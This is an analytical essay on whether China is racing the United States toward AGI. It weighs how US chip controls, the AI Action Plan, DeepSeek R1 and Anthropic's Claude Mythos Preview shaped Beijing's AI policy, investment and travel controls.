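Several company founders have stated much more ambitious goals than those in the government's documents. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek has said, "Our destination is AGI." Yang Zhilin of Moonshot called AGI the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years. Tang Jie of Zhipu, now called Z.ai, said the company was doing research related to superintelligence and aimed "to lead the world". Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced in September 2025 that the ultimate goal was superintelligence.

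Some Chinese AI developers also expect AI to improve itself. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* quotes Z.ai's chief executive, Zhang Peng, describing a closed loop in which a model receives a signal, learns from it and modifies itself. He said this shortly before the company went public, so he had a reason to sound visionary. But the article finds similar goals at other companies and in the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and warns against treating DeepSeek as the only Chinese company that cares about AGI.

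The term "AGI" can mean very little. In *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, Qian describes an "AGI Bar" in Shanghai that mocks the hype by saying it is all about bubbles. She advises anyone asking how seriously China takes AGI to specify what they mean by AGI and whom they mean by China.

Graylin found that Chinese AI companies generally define AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work", and treat it as one long-term goal among several. He contrasts this with American talk of a godlike system. The contrast is smaller than it sounds, because AI that could do nearly all human work would count as AGI by most American definitions. The difference is in what people expect to happen afterwards. Wu said he was interested in AGI because wages make up about half of the world's output, so a company that could automate the work those wages pay for would create the world's largest industry. An American executive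 could have given the same reason for wanting AGI, and even for wanting it quickly, without any interest in Chinese dominance.

Hawks also cite distillation, which is training a model on another model's outputs. Fortune (2026) reported that DeepSeek's V4, released in April, performed at about the level of American models from that February and March. Anthropic and OpenAI accuse Chinese companies of getting so close partly by distilling American models. If the accusation is true, it is strong evidence that these companies are trying to catch up with the best American models, but weak evidence that they hope to reach superintelligence first, because a company that depends on copying the leader has trouble getting past it.

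According to Anthropic, the People's Liberation Army is buying DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and support cyberattacks, and its strategists hope AI will help it overtake the American military. This undercuts the consultant Paul Triolo's claim, in The Cairo Review in 2025, that China's leading AI developers had little or no connection with the armed forces. Security hawks have good reason to worry about these purchases, but the army is using existing models to prepare for war with better weapons, and it would do that whether or not it expected a takeoff.

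### "The Most Dangerous Fiction"

"The Most Dangerous Fiction", a book chapter by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, is the best-known criticism of the race story. In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, he says the story that the United States and China are racing to dominate the world was entirely "a fiction" at first and still is in important ways. He argues that there can be no race if only one side is trying to win, and that the stronger versions of the story circulate almost entirely in the West. The AGI race that does exist is mainly between American companies. He calls the fiction dangerous because it could come true if China starts to believe it, and because Western companies use it to justify progress regardless of the consequences.

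His description of the Chinese government fits most of the evidence. In The Wire China, he and Loke add that most of the government's influential advisers doubted in 2025 that AGI was imminent. ChinaTalk also judged that its sceptic had the better case, at least about policy. But the sceptical sources are less independent than they look. Loke also contributed to the Shanghai collection, and Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote a paper with the person who wrote Transformer's article. The word "fiction" is also harsher than what Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote earlier. In *An AI race for strategic advantage*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) warned about the dangers of race rhetoric but said the rhetoric partly reflected real changes in strategy, such as China's announcement that it wanted to lead the world in AI.

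Hawks have two replies. The first is that China could be dangerous even if it isn't racing. If DeepSeek built superintelligence for profit or out of scientific curiosity, the Communist Party could still take control of it. The party already has a foothold in the company. When DeepSeek accepted outside money in June 2026, Liang required investors to join a partnership he controlled, without voting rights. The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* reports that the only exception was the state's AI investment fund, which invested directly and can vote. This reply is sound, so Ó hÉigeartaigh could be right about Chinese intentions without refuting the case for staying ahead. But if he is right, the case for hurrying is weaker, because the United States has more time.

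They also reply that intentions can change quickly once the power of AI becomes plain. The Chinese government can direct companies, restrict their staff and allocate chips much more easily than the American government can. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, which largely agrees with Ó hÉigeartaigh, says only that China does not seem to be racing "at any rate in public". A secret programme is possible, though one that used hundreds of thousands of advanced chips would be difficult to hide.

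In April 2025 ChinaTalk named two signs of a change: a radical centralization of resources and a different tone in public statements. Since then the state has gained more control over AI companies and their staff, but it has not visibly gathered their chips into one project, and in Shanghai Xi promoted cooperation. Chinese companies also still give away models that a government seeking dominance would probably keep. Anyone can download Moonshot's Kimi K3, which Chen and Gu described in August as the world's largest open-source model, with 2.8 trillion parameters. This openness may not last. Graylin notes that Reuters and the *Financial Times* reported in July that Beijing was considering export limits on its most advanced models, although company leaders told him they faced no pressure to stop releasing them.

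The hawks' second reply also has an awkward consequence. If Chinese intentions can change quickly, American actions might be what changes them.

### After the chip controls of October 2022

China wanted its own chip industry long before the Biden administration restricted chip sales in 2022. It set up a national chip investment fund, known as the Big Fund, in 2014 and launched the industrial plan Made in China 2025 the following year. In 2018 the United States banned American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications firm, which nearly put it out of business. Within weeks Xi told leading scientists that China could not obtain core technologies by buying or begging for them. So part of China's chip policy before 2022 was a reaction to the United States, but the policy did not begin as one.

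The size of the Big Fund's rounds gives a rough idea of what changed.

| Year | Size of round | American action since the previous round |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 139 billion yuan | – |
| 2019 | 204 billion yuan | Restrictions on ZTE and Huawei |
| 2024 | 344 billion yuan | Chip controls of 2022 and 2023 |

The second round was 47% larger than the first. If the third had grown by the same proportion, it would have been about 300 billion yuan. It was actually 44 billion yuan (about $6 billion) larger than that, which is one crude estimate of what the chip controls added. The estimate could easily be wrong, because two rounds do not make a reliable trend and the second round already included any response to the ZTE ban. It also leaves out local subsidies and, more importantly, the effect of the controls on demand. Chinese companies that preferred Nvidia chips could no longer legally buy the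 best ones at home, which gave Huawei a market that subsidies could not have created.

Anthropic argues that the controls did not cause China's drive for self-reliance, because the main policies are years older. That is right about the drive's origin, but the controls could still have sped it up. At the Shanghai conference, Triolo saw a sharp increase in the number of Chinese companies offering clusters of AI chips. Huawei showed a system that makes up for the weakness of its individual chips by linking 8,192 of them to work like one large computer. Graylin concludes that Chinese companies now treat the chip shortage as a condition to manage rather than a crisis. They have reorganized around it, which has taken a lot of their engineers' time.

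The controls also made China less able to race. People in the industry told Graylin that Huawei's chips were roughly two generations behind the best international ones, and his Chinese contacts thought China was about five years away from usable versions of the most advanced chipmaking machines. Anthropic quotes a Chinese cloud executive who called the effect of access to American chips "huge, really huge". American policy therefore probably made China more determined to make chips, but reduced the computing power it could use for models in the meantime. Graylin judges that the policy is "working narrowly while losing ground more broadly".

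When Washington began to allow some sales of better chips to China in January 2026, Beijing reportedly urged companies to buy Chinese ones anyway. This fits two explanations about equally well. China may have been following a long-standing industrial policy that would continue even if American restrictions eased. It may also have still been reacting to the controls, because Chinese officials had learned that Washington could withdraw its permission at any time.

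Beijing also retaliated directly against the controls by restricting exports of critical minerals and rare earths, which American manufacturers need. The restrictions made the rivalry more damaging for both sides but had little to do with how fast China developed AI.

It is harder to find an effect of the controls on China's wider AI policy. The Politburo first mentioned general AI about six months after the controls, and Beijing's municipal AGI programme followed in May 2023. But OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, only weeks after the controls, and that explains the sudden interest in general AI much better than a rule about chips does. On safety, the Chinese government did not rush, and was willing to delay a leading company for the sake of control. Baidu demonstrated its chatbot, Ernie, in March 2023, then waited months for regulators to finish their rules for generative AI and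 approve a public release. Those rules were mostly about politically sensitive content, so they are little evidence of how the government treats catastrophic risks.

### After DeepSeek R1

The changes that followed DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 help to separate the effects of Chinese success from those of American pressure, because R1 was a Chinese model. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, met the premier, Li Qiang, and then Xi Jinping. In March DeepSeek's staff began to surrender their passports, the first publicly reported case at a private AI company, according to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*. At about the same time, the Chinese authorities warned leading AI entrepreneurs not to visit the United States. The authorities feared that travellers would reveal technical secrets, that American companies would acquire valuable technology,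 or that the United States would detain executives as bargaining chips.

The first two fears came from having something worth stealing, while the third had more to do with American behaviour. In 2018 Canada arrested Huawei's chief financial officer, Meng Wanzhou, at America's request, and she did not return home for nearly three years. The controls themselves were not new. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy* points out that China has long applied them to researchers in sensitive fields and the heads of state-owned companies. After R1, the government began applying them to a private AI company too, treating it more like a state laboratory.

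Investment also grew, but R1 did not cause all of it. The Bank of China announced its trillion-yuan programme in the month R1 appeared, too soon to have planned it in response. Alibaba made its commitment in February, when investors were more enthusiastic. Allen Zhu, a prominent venture capitalist who had called believers in AGI delusional, said DeepSeek was almost making him believe in it. None of this required American policy, except to the extent that chip controls had pushed DeepSeek to use its chips efficiently.

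Chinese work on AI safety continued, and at the Paris AI summit in February, Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, their counterpart to other countries' safety institutes. Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025) describes Chinese AI policy as moving in cycles, in response to events at home and abroad. Before-and-after comparisons can therefore mislead, because a change that follows an American action may only be the next phase of a Chinese cycle.

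### After the AI Action Plan

The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025 and declared in the first line that the United States was in a race for global dominance in AI. Li Qiang announced a Chinese plan for the global governance of AI a few days later, and China's AI+ Initiative followed in August. Neither looks like a response to the American plan, because governments take longer than a few days to write such plans and the phrase "AI+" had been in official Chinese reports since 2024. No source describes new travel rules, a jump in chip spending or tighter state direction that Beijing adopted because of the American plan.

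The plan may have done its damage less visibly, by weakening the case for AI safety within China. Samm Sacks, the China specialist at New America, was at the World AI Conference in Shanghai when the plan came out. She told Transformer that at one meeting a Chinese participant said its opening line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is plausible, and something similar happens in the United States, where companies have used China to argue against regulation for years.

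But this is only one remark by an unnamed person, who was speaking to an American visitor and so had a reason to blame American policy. Safety work in China over the following year is a better test, though two people who attended the same conference in 2026 came away with different impressions of it. Triolo found that thinking had advanced a great deal. He describes a growing network of institutions, in which the Shanghai AI Laboratory builds tools for testing advanced models and groups in Beijing study catastrophic risks. Graylin found that companies still treated safety as a matter of obeying the rules, and that hardly any of them gave priority to the danger of losing control of AI. He was told that regulators mostly understood safety to mean control of information.

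Both accounts can be true, because a country can have more safety researchers while its companies ignore them. Even Triolo says there is little sign that the Shanghai laboratory has the legal power to examine a company's model before release. But if the Action Plan had seriously weakened Chinese advocates of safety, their institutions would probably not have grown so much in the next twelve months. They might have grown faster without the plan, but nobody can observe that.

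Other American actions have more clearly limited cooperation. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke mention that Chinese institutions were excluded from an international network of AI safety institutes and that the United States put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on a trade blacklist. Several Chinese developers told Graylin that companies short of chips were more likely to cut corners on testing. That may be true, but people who want more chips have a reason to say it, and American companies with far more chips cut corners too.

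### After Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 was the event most likely to have shown Beijing how powerful AI is. The model was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic gave it to selected organizations, nearly all American, so that they could repair their systems before hackers had similar tools. Chinese companies were not given access. One Chinese security analyst wrote that his side was "still sharpening our swords" while the other had mounted a Gatling gun.

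ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, which collects Chinese reactions from that month, includes an analysis by China-based staff of the consulting firm IDC. Chinese banks, power companies and hospitals run on much of the same software as American ones, and the analysis warned that American companies could find out about the flaws and fix them quickly while Chinese ones had to search for them alone. This is a nearly pure security dilemma, because Anthropic shared the model for defence and doing so made China feel less secure. But the technology outlet GeekPark published a sympathetic account of Anthropic's decision not to release the model, and few commentators doubted that the danger was real.

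Over the next few months, Beijing tightened its control of AI companies. Late in April the planning agency told Moonshot, StepFun and ByteDance not to accept American capital without permission, as Fortune (2026) reported. In May officials began requiring leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get approval before travelling abroad, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026). In June the state's AI fund bought its stake in DeepSeek.

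Most details of these measures do not suggest a reaction to Mythos, although the timing does. Fortune reports that Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus, a Chinese-founded AI company, prompted the rule on American capital. The travel rules extended restrictions that DeepSeek's staff had faced since March 2025. As for the state's investment, The Next Web's *China’s Big Fund is now leading the DeepSeek round* attributes the interest in DeepSeek partly to fierce competition within China, which had turned leading AI companies into strategic assets. Officials were already protecting these companies before Mythos, which may have made them more anxious to do so.

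Bloomberg's reporting, summarized in The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world*, gives better evidence of a direct effect. By August Chinese officials feared that the United States could use Mythos as a cyber weapon, and they resented being denied even ordinary use of it. They were preparing possible sanctions on American AI companies in case Washington acted first, but had not imposed any. The article also reports that Beijing put export controls on two American rare-earth companies in June, after the Pentagon blacklisted Alibaba and the carmaker BYD. China does respond to American measures, in that case with trade restrictions of its own.

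Mythos also gave Chinese companies a reason to rely less on copying. Founder Park, an outlet for Chinese entrepreneurs, predicted that once American companies stopped selling their best models, followers would be unable to distil them or even find out how they worked. In June Anthropic released a public version, Claude Fable 5, with restrictions. Experts expected these to create further obstacles for Chinese companies (Shen, 2026, *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 curbs to create new hurdles*). It is not yet clear whether Chinese companies have responded by doing more research of their own.

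Mythos is the best available test of the hawks' prediction that Beijing will start racing when it sees what AI can do. In the months that followed, Chinese officials grew anxious and guarded their companies more closely, but they also sought a friendly tone for talks with Washington, and Xi spoke at length about safety. Nobody has reported a crash programme. The prediction has not come true yet, but it still could, because a few months is a short time in which to start such a programme, and officials can fear a hacking tool without believing in a takeoff.

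### Explanations that do not depend on Washington

Much of the apparent racing in China is companies trying to survive. Graylin says the number of AI models on display in Shanghai fell dramatically in a year, from more than 100, as weaker companies dropped out. Chinese customers pay for AI-generated video but very little for chatbots, so companies increasingly earn money abroad, where good open-weight models attract users. Local officials help companies because Beijing judges officials on jobs, tax revenue, innovation and social stability. These pressures would push companies to improve their models quickly even if American politicians had never talked about a race.

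Imitation explains much of the rest. Chinese interest in general AI rose after ChatGPT, and Chinese companies now follow American models closely. Legal scholars argue in Lawfare that knowledge about AI leaks so easily that racing ahead often speeds up competitors. American racing can therefore speed up Chinese AI without changing anyone's intentions in Beijing, by showing what is possible and providing something to copy. The effect has limits. In January 2026 Tang Jie told a conference of Chinese AI leaders that the gap with American models "may not have narrowed", according to Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*.

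In 2025 Triolo wrote in The Cairo Review that an arms race to AGI now appeared to be a self-fulfilling prophecy. He cited DeepSeek's success and Huawei's efforts to rebuild the chip supply chain as evidence. These show that China was keeping up and becoming less dependent on American technology, but not that it had begun to race for AGI. Triolo himself doubted that officials in Beijing had thought through the idea of a decisive strategic advantage.

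If the United States had never imposed chip controls or talked of a race, China would very probably still have subsidized its chip industry, spread AI through its economy and produced companies that wanted to build AGI. It would have bought many more Nvidia chips, so its models might now be better. Huawei would have fewer customers, Chinese researchers would probably travel more freely, and officials in Beijing would have less reason to suspect that American offers to cooperate on safety are meant to keep China behind.
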